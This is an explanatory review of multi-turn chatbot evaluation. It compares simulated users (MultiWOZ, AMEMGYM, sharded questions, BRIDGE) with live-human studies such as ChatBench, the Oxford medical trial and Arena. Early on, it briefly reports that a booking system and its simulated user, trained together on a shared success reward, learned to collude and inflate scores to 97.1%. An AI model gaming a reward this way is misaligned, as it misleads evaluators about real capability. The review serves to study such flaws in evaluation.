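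The table compares three booking systems. Success is the share of conversations in which the system found something suitable and gave every detail the user asked for. A separate model measures coherence by checking whether each message follows from the one before.

| System | Success, recorded user | Success, simulated user | Coherence, recorded user | Coherence, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
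| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% | 82.7 | 97.0 |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% | 82.8 | 95.9 |
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% | 83.7 | 97.1 |

MTTOD came first with the recorded user and UBAR with the simulated one, but UBAR led by only one point, and the team doesn't consider the differences between these systems significant. Every system scored higher with the simulated user. The team attributes this to the absence of mismatched messages, and the coherence scores support that explanation.

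However, the original human conversations scored 93.1 for coherence, lower than the simulated ones. The team thinks this is because people express themselves in more varied ways than the scoring model can follow. If so, the simulated user was also more predictable than a person, and part of the rise in success may have come from the user being easier to deal with. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

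The team then trained MTTOD and its simulated user together, rewarding both whenever a conversation succeeded. Success rose to an average of 97.1% over five training runs, but the wording got worse. One reply began "Cote is cb21uf", where Cote is a restaurant and cb21uf is its postcode. The high score is weak evidence that MultiWOZ is solved, because the simulated user had learned to help this particular system succeed. A fairer test would pair the trained system with a user that had never received such a reward.

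### Settling more of the conversation in advance

In AMEMGYM, a memory test by a different Cheng and colleagues, each session opens with a prepared message that implies one or more facts the assistant will need later. For example, a user might ask how to stay productive with flexible hours and no commute, which implies that he works from home on his own schedule. GPT-4.1 improvises the user's messages for the rest of the session, under instructions not to end the conversation early or reveal any fact that the test tracks.

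This protects the test. Two team members rated how clearly 200 opening messages conveyed their facts, and the ratings averaged 99.1%. They also checked whether the user's later messages contradicted the facts on file, and the consistency score averaged 99.2%. But an assistant gains little by asking good questions. If it asks whether the user still works from home, the user has to avoid answering, although a real person would say yes. AMEMGYM therefore measures whether an assistant remembers what it is told, but provides little evidence of whether it would have learned it by asking.

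In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues fix all the facts but leave their order partly open. They cut an existing test question into pieces, which they call shards. In one example, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other shards are that he is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour after melting, so the answer is five hours. A model that answers before it receives the shard about melting will probably give three hours.

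GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the pieces, picks the one that best fits the conversation and rewords it, giving at most one per turn. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user can give that number next. The order of the pieces therefore depends on the model's questions, so Chen and colleagues are only partly right to classify this test as not reactive.

The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has no pieces left, so a model can make several attempts. The 15 models still scored an average of 39% lower than they did on the complete questions, even though the extra attempts should help. When the models received the same pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so cutting up and rewording the questions explains little of the loss.

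Errors by the simulated user explain little of it either. The team read several hundred conversations and found errors by the user or the other automatic components in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

A user who gives exactly one fact at a time is unusual, and the team acknowledges that this can seem adversarial. They repeated the test with questions split into two to eight pieces, and the two models they tried became much less reliable even with two pieces. In other respects, their simulated user is easier for a model to handle than a real one, because it always stays on topic and supplies everything the model needs by the end.

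*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) goes further and plans every message before the conversation starts. The simulated user can reveal a fact, revise one or switch to a related task. For example, someone who wants a restaurant recommendation in New York might add that she is vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table instead.

The conversation is built backwards from its last turn, which has to leave the user wanting exactly what the original test question asked for, so that the original answer key still works. A language model invents plausible earlier tasks and wrong values for the user to correct later. A scheduler orders these so that, for example, each wrong value appears before its correction and the user finishes describing one task before moving to the next. GPT-5.1 checks that the invented material doesn't change the answer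 to the final question.

By default, the messages come from templates with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that". This is fixed disclosure, since nothing the model says affects the messages. For web-search questions, a language model rewrites each message to fit the previous reply, and a program checks that all the names and numbers are still there. If the rewrite fails this check twice, the user sends the template version.

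The check catches missing values but not additions. In one example from Tack and colleagues, the user says in the rewritten message that he "had two numbers swapped", which the template version doesn't mention. An addition like this could mislead the tested model about which earlier statements to ignore.

GPT-5.5's score on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% with two changes of each kind. Task switches seem to cause most of the loss, since two switches alone lowered the score to 87.5%, while it stayed at 96% or above with only new or revised facts. On database questions, the model scored 80% on the original questions and 65% after task switches. Restating the user's current request and conditions at every turn raised the score after task switches to 75%.

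Tack and colleagues reasonably conclude that models lose track of what the user wants, but part of the loss could come from the user's messages. A person might also be unsure which earlier conditions still apply after a message like "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count."

### BRIDGE: rules between two language models

Chen and colleagues tried to keep a plan while letting the user respond to the model. Their simulated user for TurnFlow is BRIDGE (Behavior-Rule-Informed Dialogue Generation Engine). Each scenario gives it a persona, facts and constraints, and an ordered list of aims. Each aim specifies which facts the user should reveal at that stage, and the last aim is to make the request that decides the verdict.

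In one scenario, a parent with a budget of 500 yuan is choosing a children's camp that can't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. Camp Gamma fits these constraints. Camp Beta has better art projects but breaks them. The parent mentions a neighbour's good experience with Beta and finally decides to book it. The model should notice that Beta doesn't fit and recommend Gamma.

BRIDGE produces each message in three steps:

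1. **Read.** A language model reads the tested model's last reply alongside the current aim, the recent conversation and the relevant hidden constraints. It fills in a structured report that covers what the model did, what it asked, which criteria it has met or missed, what information it lacks and how tense the conversation has become.
2. **Decide.** Ordinary program code takes this report and chooses the user's action, using a fixed order of priority. The options include correcting the model, supplying missing information, pointing out a contradiction, pressing a constraint harder and closing the topic.
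3. **Word.** A language model turns the chosen action and facts into a message in the persona's style. The scenario can also set an attitude for that turn, such as accepting a suggestion, resisting it or sounding unsure.

Suppose the tested model asks which days the child is free. The report would record that the model asked a question and is missing information, and under the rules the simulated parent would supply it. The parent might then write that Saturdays don't work because of swimming. An evaluator can look up why the simulated user said this, which is impossible when a single prompt handles every step.

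The rules are the same for every tested model, so the simulated user should respond in the same way when two models make the same mistake in different words. This depends on the reading step, in which a language model still has to classify both replies as the same mistake.

The table arranges the main designs from the most fixed to the least, and shows how each conversation ends.

| Design | Settled in advance | Depends on the tested model's replies | When the conversation ends |
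|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving tasks (Tack and colleagues) | Content and order of every message | Nothing by default; wording in one version | After the last planned message |
| BRIDGE (Chen and colleagues) | Facts, aims and the order of the aims | The user's action and wording | After the reply to the final request |
| Shards (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*) | All the facts and the first message | Which fact comes next, and wording | After a correct answer, or when no facts are left |
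| AMEMGYM (Cheng and colleagues) | First message of each session | All later messages in the session | After a set number of turns |
| MultiWOZ user (Cheng, Li and colleagues) | List of goals | Everything the user says | When the list is empty, someone says goodbye or thanks, or the turns run out |
| τ-bench (Yao and colleagues) | Goal, facts and personality | Everything the user says | When the user model writes a stop signal |

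The instruction-following test by Jia and colleagues is hard to place in this order, because the model's replies affect only how soon the simulated user gives up. Conversations with GPT-5 lasted an average of 19.3 turns, compared with 7.9 for the weakest of the ten models. This length is part of the result, but in the other designs an early stop can ruin the measurement.

### How well BRIDGE keeps to its plan

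Chen and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two simpler simulated users on 40 scenarios, eight from each of TurnFlow's five categories. The prompt-only user received the whole scenario and decided what to reveal and when. The preassigned-action user had an instruction for each turn, written before the conversation, and a language model turned each instruction into a message. All three users ran on the same language model and talked to the same tested model.

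People read the conversations and judged each one faithful if the user made the intended final request, revealed every essential fact, and didn't give away the answer, contradict itself or change the premise.

| Category | Prompt-only | Preassigned-action | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of changing constraints | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| A project that grows too large | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
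| Constraints that conflict | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| A hard rule that overrides a preference | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| A plan that needs rethinking | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 3 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The preassigned-action user did almost as well as BRIDGE on plans that need rethinking, but it always failed when the verdict depended on several facts that had to stay consistent. Assigning an action to each turn in advance was apparently not enough to keep those facts consistent.

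The prompt-only user succeeded only three times, but prompted users may do better on other tests. A τ-bench customer can usually mention an address or a payment method early or late without changing the correct final database. In TurnFlow, the order of the facts is part of the test, and the user has to walk into a trap without pointing it out. A more detailed prompt or a stronger model might also have done better.

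BRIDGE still failed in 5 of the 40 conversations. Because the sample is small, the true failure rate could be from about 5% to 26%. The scenarios can also be faulty. In a separate check, annotators judged that 87 of 100 scenarios had plausible facts, a final request that follows from those facts, and fair rules for passing. If the two kinds of fault are independent, about a quarter of conversations would have at least one, although many of these faults wouldn't change the verdict.

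Chen and colleagues also had three annotators rate the realism of 40 BRIDGE conversations on a five-point scale. The average scores were 4.4 for natural wording, 4.6 for coherence and 4.4 for staying in character. The annotators flagged 5.8% of turns as sounding like a template, 4.1% as too complete and 2.5% as too polite. These scores are good, but the study had no ratings of human conversations to compare them with. Natural-sounding messages also don't guarantee that a simulated user behaves like the people who will use the model.

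As a last check, Chen and colleagues replaced the language model inside BRIDGE, Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 mini and then with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 scenarios. They kept the rules and the scoring the same.

| Language model inside BRIDGE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 31% | 34% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36% | 30% | 33% | 43% |
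| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% | 29% | 33% | 44% |

No tested model's pass rate changed by more than four points, and the ranking stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained no clear advantage from talking to a user from its own family. This suggests that the rules and scenarios affect pass rates more than the choice of user model does. But GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from four points to one, so close rankings may still depend on the user model. As with borrowed histories, many individual verdicts could also have changed while the averages stayed stable, but Chen and colleagues don't report those changes for this test.

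### What the user's mistakes do to a score

A simulated user who reveals an important fact too early usually makes the test easier. One version of the dinner conversation tests whether a model will change a plan it has already made. The host is supposed to ask for a main course for six, accept the model's suggestion, later mention in passing that her sister doesn't eat fish, and then ask for a shopping list. To pass, the model has to list ingredients for a main course her sister can eat.

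Suppose the tested model suggests baked salmon. Two turns later, the host mentions her sister while asking what time to serve dinner, and the model answers only the question. It then lists salmon for six and fails.

In a second run, the simulated host mentions her sister's diet in her first message. The model suggests roast chicken and later lists chicken for six. It passes without having to change its plan, so this run doesn't test what the evaluator wanted to know. The model hasn't improved, and the host gave the same facts in both runs.

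Errors like this can noticeably raise an average. If a model passes 40% of such scenarios when the fact arrives on time and 80% when it arrives early, and the user reveals it early in 15% of conversations, the measured pass rate is

0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 80% = 46%

The evaluator should treat the case differently if the model asks about diets before suggesting anything. The host would reveal the same fact just as early, but the model would deserve credit for asking. A user who sticks rigidly to a schedule withholds the answer and penalises the model for a good question. To handle both cases properly, the user has to notice whether the model asked, which BRIDGE's reading step is designed to do.

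TurnFlow gives some idea of how much timing matters. Chen and colleagues took cases that models consistently failed in conversation and put all the user's facts and the final request into a single message. Models then passed 81.2% of the cases about changing constraints and 78.1% of those about conflicting constraints, but only 1.6% of those about plans that need rethinking.

This is a bigger change than disclosing one fact early, because it also removes the model's own earlier replies. It does not always help. On projects that grow too large, models passed 34.4% of the cases they had previously failed but failed 45% of those they had consistently passed. The effect of early disclosure therefore depends on what the scenario tests.

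A simulated user that solves the task for the model has a similar effect. In the camp scenario, the preassigned-action user said that Gamma was the only option, which was the answer the model was supposed to find. In its last message, the user contradicted this by switching to Beta. A model could pass by repeating the user's earlier answer, or fail by reasonably treating Beta as the parent's new choice.

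A simulated user who drifts from the goal can make a good answer count as wrong. The prompt-only parent moved the swimming lesson and stretched the budget before choosing Beta. It would then be sensible for a model to approve Beta, but the scoring rules still required Gamma. The same problem arises when the right answer to a recorded question has changed, but here the simulated user caused it. Leaving out a fact can be just as unfair to the model. In another scenario, the model is supposed to notice that the user has a call at 4:30 but leaves the office at 4:15, but the preassigned-action user asked for a schedule without mentioning when she leaves.

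If the simulated user stops too soon, the result depends on the scoring rules. In one conversation about a group meal, the user ended with the good news that one guest could eat raw food again, and never asked the model to check the menu. The model fails if the rules require warnings about particular dishes, but it can pass without checking the menu if they only forbid certain mistakes. In τ-bench, the run fails if the customer leaves before the agent has processed her return.

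These errors can distort rankings as well as scores, because a model's style can influence how often they happen. A model that ends each reply with "Is there anything else?" gives the simulated user more chances to say goodbye, and one that summarises the options may prompt the user to give away the answer. To check for this effect, an evaluator would have to count the user's errors separately for each tested model. Chen and colleagues couldn't do this in their comparison because all three of their simulated users talked to the same model.

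## Testing with live people

Testing with live people captures real human behavior, but the evaluator has little control over what they say. People leave things out, lose interest and ask questions that no designer would have planned. Evaluators therefore control conditions such as who takes part, which task they get and which model they talk to, and let the conversation run freely.

### How a live study works

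In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people work with a chatbot to answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The questions cover three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics, and "moral scenarios", which ask whether a character has done something clearly wrong.

The main study had 650 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each received $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus 10 cents for every correct answer. The bonus was meant to make participants care about the answer, as someone with a real question would, but it also gave them a reason to look answers up elsewhere. A pilot suggests that few did. In it, the bonus raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and in 63 of the 66 cases where someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one, the new answer was the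 chatbot's.

Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a subject, a batch of 12 questions and one of two models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, whose name they didn't know. On those nine, some could use the chatbot immediately, while others first had to answer each question alone. Trying alone first shows how much the chatbot changes a person's answer, but it may also change what the person asks, so the researchers tested both arrangements.

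Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question. They could talk to it however they liked, but couldn't paste in the question. The main study and two pilots produced 7,336 conversations in total. The comparisons below use only the main study.

### Participants and readers as judges

ChatBench doesn't need a human judge because each question has one right answer. In an open-ended conversation, either the person who took part or someone who reads the transcript has to judge the result, and the two may disagree.

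*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) reviews 20 papers on chatbots for casual conversation. Sixteen used static evaluation, in which a system adds one reply to a recorded conversation and an outsider rates it. Only two had people talk to the system and rate it themselves. Finch and Choi argue that an outsider can only guess how satisfied the user was, and that a single reply can't show whether a system repeats itself or recovers from a misunderstanding. The second problem comes from using a prefix test, so even a perfect judge wouldn't fix it.

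Finch and Choi examined the first problem separately, using 100 complete conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition. The people who had talked to the chatbot had already rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers chose 20 conversations with each rating. One of the two, an experienced dialogue researcher, then rated the transcripts. Agreement between the expert and the participants was very low, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping the ratings into "low" and "high" raised kappa only to 0.22. The expert was also harsher, giving the top rating to 3 conversations, compared with 20 for the participants.

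This is a small study with one reader, and some of the disagreement must come from participants having different standards. It still gives good reason not to use a reader's rating as a measure of the user's satisfaction. The reader may be the better judge of factual accuracy, though. In the 2021 question-answering study, Li and colleagues noticed that participants often marked "no answer" as wrong without checking whether the passage contained one, and tended to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question. The team therefore used separate checkers, who had to decide whether a question was answerable before they saw the system's reply.

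Many studies of open-ended tasks rely on participants' impressions. Readers can judge the finished work, but only participants can report whether an assistant's questions annoyed them. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a randomised trial of CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to work with users over several turns. The 201 participants each wrote a document with one of several anonymous assistants, and those with CollabLLM thought that their documents were better and the experience more pleasant. Participants found the original Llama model repetitive when it was instructed to ask clarifying questions.

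### What ChatBench found

Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, 50 times per question. In one version, the model had to answer with a single letter, as on many leaderboards. In the other, it received the full question and could answer freely. The table uses the free answers.

| Subject | Model | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Person with model, after trying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
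| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| | Llama | 81% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| High-school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| | Llama | 45% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| | Llama | 40% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| | Llama | 46% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
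| | Llama | 79% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

People with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios. They scored 7 to 9 points lower in elementary mathematics, 12 to 15 in high-school mathematics, 13 in physics and 21 in college mathematics. With Llama, the only significant difference was in moral scenarios, where people using the model scored 23 to 25 points higher than Llama alone. This doesn't show that the chatbot helped, since people scored 79% without it.

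On average, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. The lead was 9 points when people used them immediately and 5 when people had tried the question first. This is a large drop for someone deciding whether a cheap model is good enough.

Scores on the single-letter version differed from those of people using the model by an average of 21 points, compared with 10 for free answers. About half of the apparent gap between the benchmark and people therefore came from forcing the model to answer with one letter, and had nothing to do with users.

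Averages also hide how poorly a model's accuracy on a particular question predicts the accuracy of people using it. Across questions, the correlation was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that, even with so few answers per question, it would have been at least 0.88 if people using the model were as likely to be right as the model alone. Adding people's solo accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation to 0.55 for those who had first tried the question on their own and 0.63 for those who hadn't.

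### Where the answers went wrong

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the conversations. Only 34% fit the assumption behind a benchmark, that the person essentially repeats the question, gets an answer and submits it.

The researchers then looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that a person using it got wrong. Across more than 300 such conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In most of these conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question, and people often left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. So people's wrong answers resulted mostly from what they asked, and less often from ignoring a correct reply.

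The ban on pasting probably makes this effect larger. Chang and colleagues argue that people with real questions usually have no written question to paste. That argument is reasonable for someone wondering about a symptom or a recipe, but a student with a homework sheet would often copy or photograph it. The model-alone score is probably closer to what that student would get.

People could also improve on the model. In some conversations, they reached the right answer to a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot gave the right answer after the person put the problem differently. Among participants who answered alone first, the chatbot helped correct 54% of wrong answers, while only 10% of right answers became wrong.

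Like the coding experiments by Pan and colleagues, ChatBench doesn't test replay, but its dataset is large enough to test it by sending Llama the messages people wrote for GPT-4o.

### Training a simulated user on the conversations

Chang and colleagues used the conversations to train a simulated user based on GPT-4o. The simulated user is given the question and either writes the next message or submits an answer. A conversation with k messages from a person becomes k + 1 training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer.

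They trained it on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. For each test question, it held ten conversations with each chatbot, and they compared its accuracy with that of the people who had answered the same question.

| How they predicted people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
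| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Training the simulated user raised the correlations by 0.22 and 0.26. Before training, it made too few of the mistakes people make and was right far too often. The untrained user's results correlated less with people's results than those of the model alone, so adding this user made the test worse at predicting which questions people would get wrong.

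The trained user's advantage over the model alone is smaller, at 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Llama. It had also learned from people's conversations with the same two chatbots about the same subjects, so the results don't show how well it would predict conversations with a newer model. Outsiders can now test this, because Microsoft's *ChatBench* page offers trained simulated users for download.

### People seeking medical advice

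Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap in a larger randomised study led from Oxford, *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

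When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often gave the chatbot incomplete information, and they didn't always adopt a relevant condition when it suggested one.

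Bean and colleagues then had a language model play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the people, and their results didn't predict where people would fail. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could have released it with far too much confidence. The models are old, and the participants were acting out someone else's illness, so the exact figures may not apply to a worried patient today. But a better model can't fully make up for a symptom the user never mentions, unless it asks about it.

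### Different questions for different models

In live conversations, each model gets different questions, so a higher score may partly reflect easier ones. In the study by Li and colleagues, about a third of the questions people asked BERT had no answer in the passage, compared with a fifth for GraphFlow, even though both systems had the same passages and opening questions.

The systems' replies help explain this. BERT replied "no answer" to 42.3% of questions, while GraphFlow did so for only 14.7%. Even a wrong answer quoted from the passage gives people something to ask about next, but after "no answer" they have to guess what else the passage might contain.

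Random assignment is the usual remedy for unfair comparisons because it makes the people who use each model similar on average. Their later questions may still differ in difficulty, but any systematic difference in those questions is an effect of the model. An evaluator who wants to know how well people get on with a model should leave that effect in the score. One who wants to compare the models' skill can report results for each kind of question separately or give every model the same questions afterwards.

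Controlling the tasks also helps. In ChatBench, every question has a known answer and people assigned to either model work on the same set, so only the wording and the follow-up messages vary. But randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance. Working alone, people assigned to GPT-4o scored 28% on college mathematics and those assigned to Llama scored 40%, while in physics the GPT-4o group scored 55% and the Llama group 46%. Part of GPT-4o's lead when people use the models for physics may therefore come from its group being better at physics.

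Having each person use several models removes this kind of difference. Each person then needs a different task for each model, since nobody can solve the same problem afresh. The order of the models should be random because people improve with practice or get tired.

Repeated answers from one person also contain less information than answers from different people. If each person gives m answers whose correlation is ρ, the effective number of answers is roughly the total divided by

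1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person gives nine answers and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, for example, 630 answers carry about as much information as 350 independent ones. The standard errors that Chang and colleagues report allow for variation between questions and between answers, but not for this correlation. Their largest differences would easily remain significant after a correction. The GPT-4o result for college mathematics, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, is less secure.

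### One follow-up for two models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, deals with differences between people by showing the same person replies from two models at once. This works well for a single question, but follow-ups are harder because one message has to suit two different replies.

In the dinner example, suppose one model suggests salmon and the other suggests chicken. If the host asks how long to bake the salmon, the second model receives a message about a dish it never mentioned. For that model, the live user's message is no better than a badly chosen recorded one. The host could instead ask for "a shopping list for the main course", which suits both models but is less like what she would say to either alone.

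According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated on 20 November 2026, the same two models receive follow-up messages until the user votes. Arena then reveals their names and picks new models for the next response. Arena's *FAQ* adds that earlier context may not carry over to a new pair.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyzes votes from April to July 2025, describes which earlier replies the site passed to new models after a vote at that time. Both new models received the winning reply as part of their history. If the user chose a tie or disliked both replies, each new model received the reply from its own side of the screen. About 30% of votes came after an earlier vote in the same session, so the models being compared were continuing a conversation that other models had begun. These later votes were in effect prefix tests in which a live user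 wrote the latest message.

Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash declined less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. LMArena takes this as a sign that Gemini models do better when the conversation history contains replies from Gemini models. Another possible explanation is that users who have just voted for one Gemini model like its style and so vote for another. The same comparison gave mixed results for GPT models.

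Arena later found a similar effect in another kind of battle. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters favoured models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for this in its ranking formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and predicts votes from the difference. In simplified form, the corrected version is

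log(chance that A wins / chance that B wins) = θ_A − θ_B + γ(s_A − s_B)

Here s is 1 if the model comes from the same organisation as the earlier replies and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the advantage, which Arena estimates from the votes. The correction removes the average advantage. If some organisations' models gain more from a familiar history than others, as the 2025 data suggest, a single γ will correct too little for some and too much for others.

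Arena's newer Agent Mode, for long tasks such as building a website, avoids shared follow-ups. According to Arena's guide, each conversation goes to one randomly chosen model, which the user can't identify. Arena scores the model on what happens during the work, including whether users confirm that a task is done, praise the model or complain. Arena treats this as a large randomised trial, with 128,244 sessions in one week. The assignment isn't fully random, because the system may switch to another model if a response is likely to fail.

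Models also had unequal opportunities to do well on the steerability score, which originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to get credit, and one that made none got no credit. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every reply it can judge, so a model now gets credit for work that needed no correction.

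## How closely simulated users match people

The simulated patients in the Oxford study and the untrained simulated users in ChatBench both did better than real people with the same chatbots. How much this matters depends on what an evaluator wants to learn. A simulated user might match people in how it talks, in how often the tested model succeeds with it, or in how a test that uses it ranks models. Matching people in one of these ways does not guarantee matching them in the others.

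### Three kinds of match

Suppose an evaluator tests three models that handle requests from a shop's customers, using both people and two simulated users. One simulated user is polite and writes long messages that include every detail. The other is blunt and writes much as real customers do.

| Model | Success with people | Success with the polite simulated user | Success with the blunt simulated user |
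|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 81% | 50% |
| B | 54% | 76% | 54% |
| C | 45% | 70% | 57% |

The polite simulated user doesn't talk like people, and it makes every model look much better than it is. It still ranks the three models correctly, so a shop that only wants the best one would choose the right model. A shop that requires 75% success before release would wrongly accept A and B. The blunt simulated user talks like people, and the models' average success with it is 53.7%, the same as with people, but it ranks the models in reverse order.

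Let p be a model's success rate with people and b the number of points that a simulated user adds or takes away. Then

measured gap between A and B = (p_A − p_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If b is the same for both models, it cancels out when their scores are compared. The polite simulated user adds 19 points to A's score and 22 to B's, so their real gap of 8 points shrinks to 5. The ranking reverses only if b for the weaker model exceeds b for the stronger one by more than the real gap. A study that tests only one model can measure b for that model, but it can't show whether the simulated user ranks models correctly.

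### Whether simulated users talk like people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. In it, 451 people in the United States played the customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test, and 31 language models played the same customers. The people and the models all talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, for 495 conversations.

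The table compares the messages of one widely used simulated user, GPT-4o, with those of people.

| Share of the user's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| With a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| With an expression of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| With a change of approach, such as "on second thought" | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273". In the same role, GPT-4o gave those details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

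When an agent found the wrong booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the pattern. Their word counts show that simulated users complain less and change course more than people do, but the counts cover all messages, including those that don't follow a mistake, so they don't measure how either group reacts to a particular error.

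To compare all 31 models, the team scored each feature of the messages from 0 to 100. If M is the simulated user's rate and H the human rate, then

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scored about 48 on politeness and 7 on short messages. The team averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour. They then combined the four averages with one score for how often the agent succeeded and another for how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent matched people's. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while comparing one group of people with another gave 92.7. Models that are better in general were not reliably better at playing customers.

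The real gap may be wider, because the team used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which participants had followed their role well enough. This was reasonable, since some participants may not have tried, but it probably removed some of the confused and careless behaviour of real customers.

Some differences depend on the task and the prompt. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also used τ-bench and found simulated users too polite, with polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% of people's. Simulated users asked questions about twice as often as people did. But their messages averaged 13.4 words, about the same length as people's. In mathematics tutoring, by contrast, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found in *SimulatorArena* that a simulated student with only a basic prompt wrote 89.5 words per message, compared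 with 15.5 for real students.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a human user on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This shows that correcting one habit can make others worse, though they tested only one prompt and a better one might have worked.

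Training has had mixed results too. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, characters or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general models. Three of them are small and, unlike the tuned simulated user in ChatBench, none had the advantage of learning from people doing the tasks they were tested on.

### Whether the tested model succeeds as often

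The GPT-5.2 agent completed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because simulated users volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. That explanation is plausible, but the team didn't vary each behaviour separately to see which ones raise the success rate.

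A lower success rate doesn't prove that simulated users are realistic either. The agent did worse with the four specially trained simulated users than with people, and the team attributes this to the simulators' poor grasp of complicated instructions.

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether the choice of simulated user changes an agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. Average success was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gap of nearly nine points is larger than many differences between competing agents. Part of it may come from training data rather than how the models converse, since Sonnet 4.5 is recent enough to have been trained on the tasks. The choice of language model mattered less for BRIDGE, the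 rule-based simulated user, so stricter rules may reduce this variation.

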